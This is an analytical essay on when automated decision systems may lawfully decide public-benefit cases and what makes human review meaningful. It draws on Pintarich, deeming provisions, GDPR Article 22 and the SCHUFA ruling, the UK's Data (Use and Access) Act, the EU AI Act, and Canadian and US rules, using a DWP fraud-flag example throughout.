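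No test result could refute Smith's claim that these systems reckon rather than judge, which is a problem if an authority wants to use it as a reason to expect errors. A system that outperformed officials on every measurable task could still be reckoning in his sense. Many officials would also fall short of his standard when they are tired. Smith presents the standard as an aspiration for human thinking, so he might accept this, but an aspiration is a poor guide to which of two real arrangements will treat claimants better.

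An officer's caring about the outcome could matter to a claimant in two ways. First, it may lead the officer to notice that a case does not fit its category, for instance that the "undeclared income" is a neighbour's loan for a funeral. That would be an advantage in skill, which experiments could test. Second, a claimant may be owed the attention of somebody who cares about the outcome. Sales makes a similar point about oral hearings, saying that part of their value lies in the experience of "being listened to by a fellow human being". This second reason does not weaken as systems improve, but it supports human attention only where people actually give it, which an officer approving flags at speed does not.

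Smith also feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less than judgement from one another. This fear bears on officials more directly than his theory of mind does. A manager who measures officers by cases closed per hour has probably already begun to expect less than judgement from them.

### Authority: McCann's "site of discretion"

The strongest legal version of the principle comes from Canada. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) argues that an algorithm "is not a site of discretion". McCann does not object to automating decisions that leave an official nothing to weigh, such as British Columbia's lottery for moose-hunting permits or Vancouver's dog licences, which go to any owner who supplies the information and pays. But under the by-law, whether a dog is "aggressive", and must therefore wear a muzzle, depends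 on whether it has a known propensity to attack without provocation, and somebody has to evaluate the evidence for that.

McCann treats discretion in public law as a power combined with duties. The official must stay within the power, avoid arbitrariness and bias, keep an open mind and really consider the case. He writes that "while no outcome is guaranteed, discretion is", meaning that a claimant has a right to this process but not to a particular outcome.

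He then argues that a system either follows fixed instructions, which fetters the discretion, or varies its outputs at random, which is arbitrary. Either way, no variation in its outputs results from reconsidering the criteria.

This account of what machines can do is too simple. A language model that processes the details of the neighbour's loan may produce a recommendation that no designer foresaw, and that recommendation will come neither from a rule about loans nor from chance. Philosophers have also applied much the same dilemma to human brains, usually without concluding that officials lack discretion.

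The argument about duty is better and does not depend on the dilemma. If Parliament gives a choice to the Secretary of State, and through that office to authorised officers, a claimant is entitled to have one of them make it. Skill at making such choices does not give a system the authority to make them, just as it does not give a retired investigator that authority. Courts may even doubt that there is a decision when nobody has thought about the case. In *Pintarich* (2018), a majority of an Australian appeal court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

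A system lacks authority to decide wherever the law has named a person and nothing has extended the power to software. This is a fact about legislation, and a legislature can change it by authorising a system to decide. Some Australian statutes already do this. McCann's further claim, that discretionary decisions should stay with people, is an argument to put to legislators.

McCann allows officials to use algorithms as tools. In his hypothetical example, an animal charity with a statutory power to rehome abandoned dogs feeds its adoption forms into a model, which recommends approval, rejection or further review. An employee looks at what the model highlighted, scans the rest of the form for a reason to depart from the recommendation, finds none and follows it. McCann concludes that the employee has exercised discretion, which is plausible if the employee really looked for such a reason.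 He warns that an employer could prevent this check by setting a pace of work that staff can meet only by relying on the algorithm, so that they never form an opinion of their own.

In his account, people also exercise discretion when they decide to use an algorithm, select and design it, prepare its inputs and interpret its output. Setting the threshold for a fraud flag is an example. Moor would have people set basic goals and the priorities among them, and deciding how many honest claimants may suffer to catch one dishonest one is surely close to setting such a priority. The person who sets the threshold therefore exercises something like discretion over thousands of claims, but may not hold the power that the law gave to the officer.

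### Answerability and the responsibility gap

If the officer and DWP answer for what happens, it ought to be fair to hold them responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines it is not. His argument is roughly this. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The maker and operator of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour, and the machine cannot bear the responsibility. Nobody can fairly be held responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

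The weak step in Matthias's argument concerns prediction. DWP may be unable to foresee which honest claimants its model will flag, but it can estimate how many. In the example with 10,000 claims, the model wrongly flagged 490 people. An authority that runs such a model knows it will wrongly flag some people, and not knowing who they will be is no excuse. Many official models also stop learning once they are in use, so staff can test them before release. Matthias's argument is stronger when a system keeps changing, or when it fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

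Even then, "responsibility" covers several things, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides into culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). Matthias's conclusion is most convincing about culpability, since perhaps nobody deserves blame for a particular wrong flag. But the authority can still explain what happened, restore the payment and change the model, and a claimant facing eviction needs those things more than someone to blame.

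Schmitz and Bryson extend the reply by blaming the design of the technology and the institution for lost responsibility. Under their stricter definition, an ethics sink is a responsibility gap that people have hidden by treating the wrong thing as a moral agent, for example by saying that "the system refused you".

Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, whether or not it is conscious. Bureaucracies control their staff through rewards and penalties, which works because people dependably dislike losing money, rank or liberty. An engineer can make a program respond to penalties, but can remove that response just as easily. Other philosophers have proposed censuring artificial agents by modifying or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is maintenance, and compare it to swatting a fly, which nobody would describe as holding the fly responsible.

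Companies cannot feel pain either, but the law holds them responsible, and they have assets that people mind losing. Giving DWP's model legal personality would give the claimant a defendant with no money and no power to restore the payment.

Schmitz and Bryson instead propose a framework with three requirements. An authority should maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that a system affects. People should be able to verify that outputs are correct and appropriate where they are used. And the authority should introduce AI only where it does not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its "stewardship", meaning its capacity to keep the state working over the long term. They think stewardship depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction that others would carry out. Using a single model in every office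 would reduce that variety. *Noise* counts the same variation as error, and nobody seems to have a good way to tell the useful part from the rest.

The word "just" matters in the first requirement because an authority could name an accountable officer for each flag without giving that officer any means of checking it. There would then be no formal gap in responsibility, but the officer would take the blame for a system others controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

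The requirement to verify outputs is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They claim that officials can always evaluate a system by its results, even without understanding how it works. Their example is a tool that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a person can check by comparing the documents. An officer cannot check an output of "high risk of fraud" this way, because the truth may emerge only after an investigation, and may never emerge if nobody investigates the claim. Their argument therefore shows that a bureaucracy need not lose track of responsibility, at least where it can test the systems it uses, but it does not show whether DWP has kept track of it.

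### Arguments that cross from one sense to another

Most bad arguments about the principle switch from one sense of judgement to another. For instance, evidence that a system is skilled does not give it authority. Moor imagines a world where computers drive far more safely than people, and accidents rise sharply whenever a person overrides them. He concludes that it might then be right to prevent overrides. If officials' overrides did similar damage, that would be a serious argument for changing the law, but an officer still would not be entitled to treat the flag as a decision while regulation 44 refers to "the Secretary of State".

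A legal requirement that a person decide is also not evidence that people decide better than systems, and DWP's assurance that real people make the final decision does not show how good those decisions are. The officer must answer for the result because the claimant needs somebody who can explain and correct the decision, however good the system is.

The principle therefore holds in two of its senses. A system has no authority to decide unless the law grants it, and for now no system can answer for a decision as an official or a public body can. The principle is false as a general claim about skill, so a public body that wants to rely on that claim for a particular task has to test the system against its own staff on that task.

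The result of that test also affects what officials have to answer for. If a flag were right far more often than the officers who read it, an officer who ignored it without a reason would have to account for that. Whether officers and systems do better together than either does alone is a separate question, and some experimental results are discouraging.

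## Checking whether the legal power allows a system to be used

An officer who reads the fraud flag and then asks the claimant some questions needs no special legal authority to use the flag in this way. If DWP wanted the model to stop payments with nobody looking, it would need a law that allowed this. Most real uses fall between the two, and four questions help to place them:

1. Whom does the statute name as the decision-maker?
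2. Does it lay down a fixed rule, call for an evaluation (whether someone is "of good character", say) or leave a discretion?
3. Will the system advise, sort cases or decide them?
4. If the system will decide, does legislation expressly allow that?

The first two depend only on the statute, so a department's lawyers can answer them before anyone buys software.

### Why software does not inherit the minister's power

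Under public law's rule against unauthorised delegation, a person or body given a power by Parliament cannot pass it to somebody else unless the law allows that. If an Act tells a licensing committee to decide whether an applicant is fit to run a pub, the committee cannot leave the decision to its clerk, however able the clerk is.

If the rule applied strictly to ministers, government could not function, because no Secretary of State could read every benefit file. The English Court of Appeal addressed this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a factory in wartime, and the factory's owners complained that an official had made the decision without the minister considering it. Lord Greene held that the official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it, and for wrongly giving important work to somebody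 too junior to do it.

This doctrine has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally and a junior minister had considered it instead.

Lord Greene was describing people who hold office under the minister, which a program does not, so his reasoning does not clearly allow software to act for the minister too. An ordinary power to delegate does not clearly help either, because such powers usually refer to a "person" or an "officer". The argument for including software is that a program follows the department's instructions more faithfully than most officials do, and the minister can answer to Parliament for its results. A court might one day extend the doctrine to software, at least for simple decisions. Until then, a department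 that relies on this argument puts every decision its system makes at risk.

### What the decision involves and what the system does

Many statutes mix fixed rules with evaluation, so the second question needs an answer for each step of a decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives deciding whether to begin an investigation as an example of evaluation, one that is easy to overlook. Many fraud models are meant to help with this decision.

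A department also has to recheck the power whenever Parliament amends the Act, because the answer can change after a system is running. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job-seekers who miss appointments or don't meet other obligations, and its software cancelled some people's payments. Parliament then amended the law to make cancellation discretionary, but the software kept cancelling payments. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found those cancellations unlawful, in a report subtitled *when the law is changed but the system isn't*.

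The Office of Parliamentary Counsel views automation broadly, including recommendations, summaries, commentary on the law and data matching. But it calls for express authority only where the system itself makes the decision, so the need for that authority depends on whether the system really only advises.

Whether a system's output determines a decision depends on whether staff can change that output, not on what the department calls the system. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to an Australian Senate committee, describes an assessment tool that has set funding packages for older Australians since 2024. Human assessors have had to accept its results. The agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, planned a similar tool called I-CAN. Staff would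 interview the person but could not amend the plan that the tool generated, only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. But if those assessors cannot change the outcome, they only supply the data and the tool's output determines the plan.

Sorting is harder to classify. A program that puts files in order of urgency determines only who waits, but if nobody looks at some of those files, it also determines the outcome of those cases.

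Data-protection law places separate limits on decisions made solely by automated means, and a department needs to comply with those limits as well as with the statute that gives it the power to decide.

### The letter nobody read

If an agency skips these questions, a computer may produce something that looks like a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether such an output was legally a decision.

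In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 gives the Commissioner of Taxation power to do this where, for instance, special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated the power to the Deputy Commissioner, and Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

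Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax of $821,762.75 while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "be all over and done with". Pintarich answered, "put it in writing so I can take it to the bank".

Celantano then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location without Celantano reading it. The letter said "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax, so on its face the letter waived more than $300,000 in interest for Pintarich. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

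Pintarich's bank relied on the letter and lent him money, and he paid on the due date. In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of the interest and asked for another $344,604.90 within 14 days. It later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already exercised its power to decide the matter by issuing the letter, so it could not decide it again.

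The two judges in the majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter's natural reading was that $839,115.43 would clear the whole debt. He still lost, because they held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive more than $75,000. He had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

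The majority took this two-part test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case about when a decision becomes final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue and that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought that such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already handle government decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the letter as a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. In his view, an authority could not disown such a letter by pointing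 to what its officer had privately thought. Kerr also noted that the bank had relied on the letter, though neither side had raised this.

Kerr's view seems the better one. People usually defend a requirement of human thought as a protection for the citizen, but here it protected the tax office from the consequences of its officer's failure to read a letter. The less attention an officer gives a matter, the easier it is for the authority to say that there was no decision. The tax office could point out that, before Pintarich paid, it had also sent him statements showing interest still accruing. But a taxpayer with a specific letter from the office about his debt could reasonably assume that the statements had not yet been updated to reflect it.

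The rule can also make it harder for people to challenge an outcome. If a computer stops a claimant's payment, there may be no "decision" for a court to review. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) warns that this may give agencies a perverse incentive to automate in order to avoid judicial review.

Whether an authority has made a decision should depend on what it did and what it told the person. Whether the decision was lawful should be a separate question, which can depend on whether anyone considered the case. If nobody did, a court can set the decision aside. This approach would not have guaranteed Pintarich his waiver because, as Kerr pointed out, an authority may sometimes treat its own legally defective decision as void and decide again, though the tax office chose not to argue this.

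*Pintarich* is narrower than its reputation suggests, because nobody had set up the template system to decide about interest. The court therefore did not have to say what happens when an agency does use a computer to decide. Pintarich's lawyers also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not fairly go back on it, but they raised these points only on appeal and the court refused to hear them. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to take the case. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) calls this a missed opportunity.

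### Laws that let a computer decide

Legislatures can avoid the problem by authorising computer decisions in advance. Britain did this for benefits in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make the Secretary of State's decisions under a list of benefit laws. The list seems to cover suspensions as well as awards. If so, the words "the Secretary of State" in regulation 44 do not by themselves rule out a suspension by software. The fraud flag is still not a suspension, because DWP leaves the decision to suspend to an officer.

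Section 2 dates from a time when benefit computers mostly applied formulas, and it does not distinguish between applying a formula and exercising a discretion. A court might hesitate to apply the section to a discretionary decision that depends on hardship, particularly if the program did not take hardship into account and so fettered the discretion.

Australia usually relies on "deeming" provisions, which treat a computer's result as if it were a named person's own decision. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that authorise computer decisions, across 11 federal agencies. Brennan and colleagues report that the number had reached 46 by 2024.

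The best argument for a deeming provision is that it solves the problem raised by *Pintarich*. The computer's result counts as a decision that somebody has to defend in court, and the agency cannot avoid this by showing that no official thought about the case. When a payment follows from a few undisputed facts, the provision also saves officials from pretending to consider thousands of files that require no judgement.

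But a deeming provision works only for the decisions it covers. It would probably not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office had only sent him a wrongly worded letter and had not arranged for a computer to decide about interest. To protect people in his position, Parliament would need a separate rule that holds an authority to what it tells people.

The fiction also causes problems. If a court asks whether the decision-maker considered the claimant's illness, it has to look for the answer in the design of a program. The fiction may not even guarantee a named human. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires legislation to nominate a "natural person", but its list of usual nominees includes an entity with its own legal personality, which may well be an organisation.

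These costs are largest when the decision involves discretion, which is why a new law for the NDIS has caused a dispute. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). As introduced that May, the bill let the head of the agency arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve a discretion, an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. It listed provisions of the Act that this would cover and let the minister add others. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretion.

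The government described the automation more modestly. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, refers to "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". That may be all the agency intends to automate at first, but the power would remain if its plans changed.

Brennan and colleagues argue that discretion generally needs a person, because AI systems rely on patterns in data and can rarely assess individual circumstances, "no matter how sophisticated the system". This prediction about technology may not hold. Their objection to how the bill handled mistakes is stronger. Under the bill, only the head of the agency could replace a computer's result with a better one. The head could not delegate this power and did not have to consider requests to use it. Brennan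 and colleagues also feared that participants might lose internal review of automated results, because the existing Act bars the head from reviewing the head's own decisions.

Their proposed exception is less convincing. It would let a computer exercise discretion where this is clearly and unambiguously to the person's benefit. That works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to excuse a late form, but works badly for a support plan. Every approval of a plan also fixes an amount, and approving half of what someone needs is not unambiguously to their benefit.

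The government amended the bill in July and again in August, and it became law on 20 August 2026. One of the July amendments requires the head of the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Advocates may spot a bad rule in that time, but the notice does not help a participant whose circumstances the rule does not fit.

### Germany and Estonia

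Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is an area in which courts largely accept the authority's own evaluation, as they often do with examination grades.

The second exclusion covers fewer decisions than it seems to, because German courts normally review for themselves how an authority has applied a broad statutory term, such as whether a trader is "reliable". The authority then has no margin of assessment, although it has to evaluate the evidence. Section 35a would therefore not stop the legislature from automating such a decision, even though the Office of Parliamentary Counsel in Australia would class it as an exercise of judgement. The section also does not apply to systems that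 only make recommendations, even if officials follow nearly every one.

German tax and social security law have separate provisions that permit full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can supply that reason themselves, because the return must have a field for facts they think an official should look at. This is sensible because people with unusual cases often know that they are unusual, while the program may be unable to detect this. Other countries could copy the field cheaply.

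In Estonia, forest owners who plan to fell trees must notify the Environmental Board, which checks the plan and registers it. The Board's information system registered many of these notifications automatically, and opponents of the felling went to court. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in substance, that an automated decision must meet the same legal requirements as an official's. If the program cannot carry out an assessment that the law requires, an official must do it.

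The Estonian approach has the advantage of not depending on how a task is labelled. Registering a felling notification sounds like clerical work, but the felling may disturb a protected habitat, and the form may not contain enough information to show whether it will. The Estonian test also adjusts as systems improve, whereas section 35a would exclude a program even if it exercised discretion better than any official. The disadvantage is uncertainty. A German official can often tell from the statute whether full automation is allowed, while an Estonian authority may learn only from a court that its program left out something the law required.

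### Reform in Australia

Australia has been trying to replace its scattered provisions with a general law. In July 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) records that the government agreed in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in mid-2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, which her department had been considering since 2024.

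On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which tracks its progress, summarises it as preventing the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. The bill would create no new power to automate, so an agency would still need authority from another Act. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. OPAX lists no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced.

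Parliament has therefore authorised more automation in the NDIS before agreeing on general safeguards for it. As of late 2026, an Australian official still has to check the particular Act to find out whether a system may decide a case.

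## Deciding whether human involvement is real enough in law

Suppose DWP can lawfully use its fraud flag, and two claimants lose Friday's payment because of it. Software suspended the first claimant's payment as soon as the flag appeared. An officer saw the same flag on the second claimant's file and suspended that payment. UK data-protection law entitles the first claimant to be told about the decision, give her side, have a person look at the case and contest the outcome. The second claimant lost the same amount but has none of these particular rights.

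Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the special safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. The second claimant can still argue that the officer broke the ordinary rules of public law. But a suspension alone seems to carry no right of appeal, so he may have to go to judicial review. If the officer only clicked "approve", that click has left the claimant worse off.

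### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978.

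Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A public authority will usually need the third exception, because it has no contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money for food cannot easily refuse consent. The law must contain suitable safeguards.

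In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of the word "solely", which would let a public body avoid the article by paying a clerk to approve every output.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

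The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency that calculated the score would have no duty to explain it to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it.

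It is unclear whether the ruling covers an officer who reads a colleague's fraud score, because the gap is smaller when one authority both runs the model and decides the case. But the "draws strongly" test does not depend on who owns the model. Later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the public employment service's job-seeker scores, which its own counsellors were to use, and sent the case back to a lower court.

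Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then found that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing rules remain fully in force until then, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm NautaDutilh.

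### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, for example by giving them a fraud score.

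Article 22C allows significant decisions of this kind if the authority provides the four safeguards that the first claimant has: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data such as health information, which many Universal Credit files contain. A public body that uses such data will normally need both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

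The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations about it, which Parliament must approve. A minister could use this power to declare whether a 30-second check counts. The Act requires less human involvement from the intelligence services, treating their decisions as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Having a reviewer who could reject decisions but never does would seem to be enough, so Parliament presumably expected more of other decision-makers.

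For now, officials have a draft to work from. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data-protection regulator, expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
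- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The review has to take place before the authority applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. Under the plans for Australia's I-CAN tool, an assessor would interview a disabled person but could not amend the resulting support plan, so the assessor's role would fail the British test.

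The training criterion fits badly with DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. An employee who reviews a flagged request doesn't know that a model referred it, so they can't consider the model's limitations, but they can't defer to it either. If the employee really decides on the evidence, their involvement is surely more meaningful than that of a well-trained officer who follows every flag.

A more serious problem is that the draft's account of a "decision" excludes systems that merely apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. HMRC's 12-week rule for finding Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad might also be excluded, although it led to thousands of wrong suspensions. The ICO could reply that using airline records to infer that someone is abroad is an evaluation and not just a rule. The ICO's companion page, *What is ADM?*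 (2026), also says that simple systems can be covered. The final guidance would be clearer if it dropped the exclusion for decisions with legal effects, since Article 22A does not contain it.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has been collecting evidence on AI agents for the code.

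### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend on how an authority uses a system, so they still apply when an official makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act does not bind DWP, but a Dutch or German benefits office would have to comply with it.

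Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the developer, must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", which Article 14 describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on an output. The article specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

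Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters deserve credit for recognising that a human reviewer is not automatically a safeguard. But a provider could try to comply with only a paragraph in the user manual. Reviewers who know about a bias may also still be swayed by it, especially when they have a queue of cases waiting.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the authority that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. When a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. Article 26 does not mention time, but an officer with 30 seconds per case could reasonably argue that she lacks "support".

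The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply to the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An authority that installs a fraud model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

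The same regulation weakened a general duty to make staff literate in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding an official to the process. The department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effects, and its duties increase with the level. At the lower two levels the department may issue decisions without direct human involvement,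 while at the upper two a person must make the final decision.

This is a better way to draw the line, but the department answers the questionnaire about its own system. Suspending a benefit looks like a lower-level effect if the department considers only the payment, which it can restore the next week. The level may rise if the department also considers that the claimant could lose their home, because restoring the payment does not reverse an eviction. The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute, so a claimant may find it harder to enforce than a data-protection right.

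The US federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people, whether or not a human oversees that decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

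"Principal basis" is close to "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling. Both phrases focus on the output's influence on the decision, which is what matters to the claimant. Under either wording, however, an agency can call the output one factor among many, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Four ways to staff the same decision

DWP could arrange the suspension of flagged claims in four ways. The table applies the EU and UK tests to each, assuming for comparison that the duties in Article 26 of the AI Act already apply and that they bind DWP.

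| Who reviews the flag | Solely automated under the EU or UK GDPR? | Acceptable under Article 26 of the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Only if competent people oversee the system as a whole |
| A reviewer with 30 seconds and no file | Almost certainly | Probably not, for lack of support |
| A reviewer with the file but no power to change the result | Yes, unless someone else with that power considers the case | No, for lack of authority |
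| A reviewer with time, the file and power | Normally not | Probably, if the reviewer has the right training |

If no one reviews a suspension before the payment stops, DWP could offer a human review afterwards. Article 22C requires it to make human intervention available, but a later review does not make the suspension an AI-assisted decision, because a person becomes involved only after the decision has taken effect.

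**The reviewer with 30 seconds and no file** gets through 120 cases an hour, or 840 in a seven-hour day. She can press "reject", so she formally has the power to change the result. But she cannot discover that the "undeclared income" was a neighbour's loan for a funeral. The flag is her only information, so it is hard to deny that she "draws strongly" on it. DWP could point out that she rejects some flags, but that proves little if she has no way to tell which ones are wrong.

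A decision is still automated if the reviewer's opinion cannot affect it, even if she has the file and understands the case better than anyone else at DWP. It is less clear whether the decision is automated if she can refer doubtful cases to a manager. She has some influence on the outcome if the payment continues until the manager decides, but if it stops in the meantime, the manager's review comes too late to prevent the suspension.

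A decision normally counts as AI-assisted when the reviewer has the time, the file and the authority to change the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling leaves some doubt about this, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases even though bank staff may also have had files and authority. The ICO's criteria mostly describe what a reviewer can do, whereas the Court looked at what lenders did with the score.

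Officers who agree with the system most of the time may still be exercising judgement. If 95% of flags are right, a careful officer will agree with about 95% of them. In the example of 10,000 claims, though, only 27% of the flags were right. If officers treated 95% of those flagged claimants as fraudulent, they would be relying on the flag rather than the evidence, however much time DWP had given them.

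The Canadian directive would cover all four arrangements, and so would the American memorandum as long as the flag remained a principal basis for the suspension. An officer's careful review would not by itself exempt a system from either, although it might reduce the flag's influence.

### Does the law reward a nominal human?

Critics of the European and British approach object that it gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. A guide to AI in recruitment on the legal website Chambers sets out the choice for employers, who can either accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards, or ensure meaningful human involvement.

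The second option is legitimate if the involvement is real. But a nominal reviewer costs much less than a real one, and a claimant cannot tell which she had, because the suspension letter looks the same whether the review took 30 seconds or 30 minutes. The right to information under Article 22C applies only if the decision was automated, so the claimant may need the information to prove that she is entitled to it.

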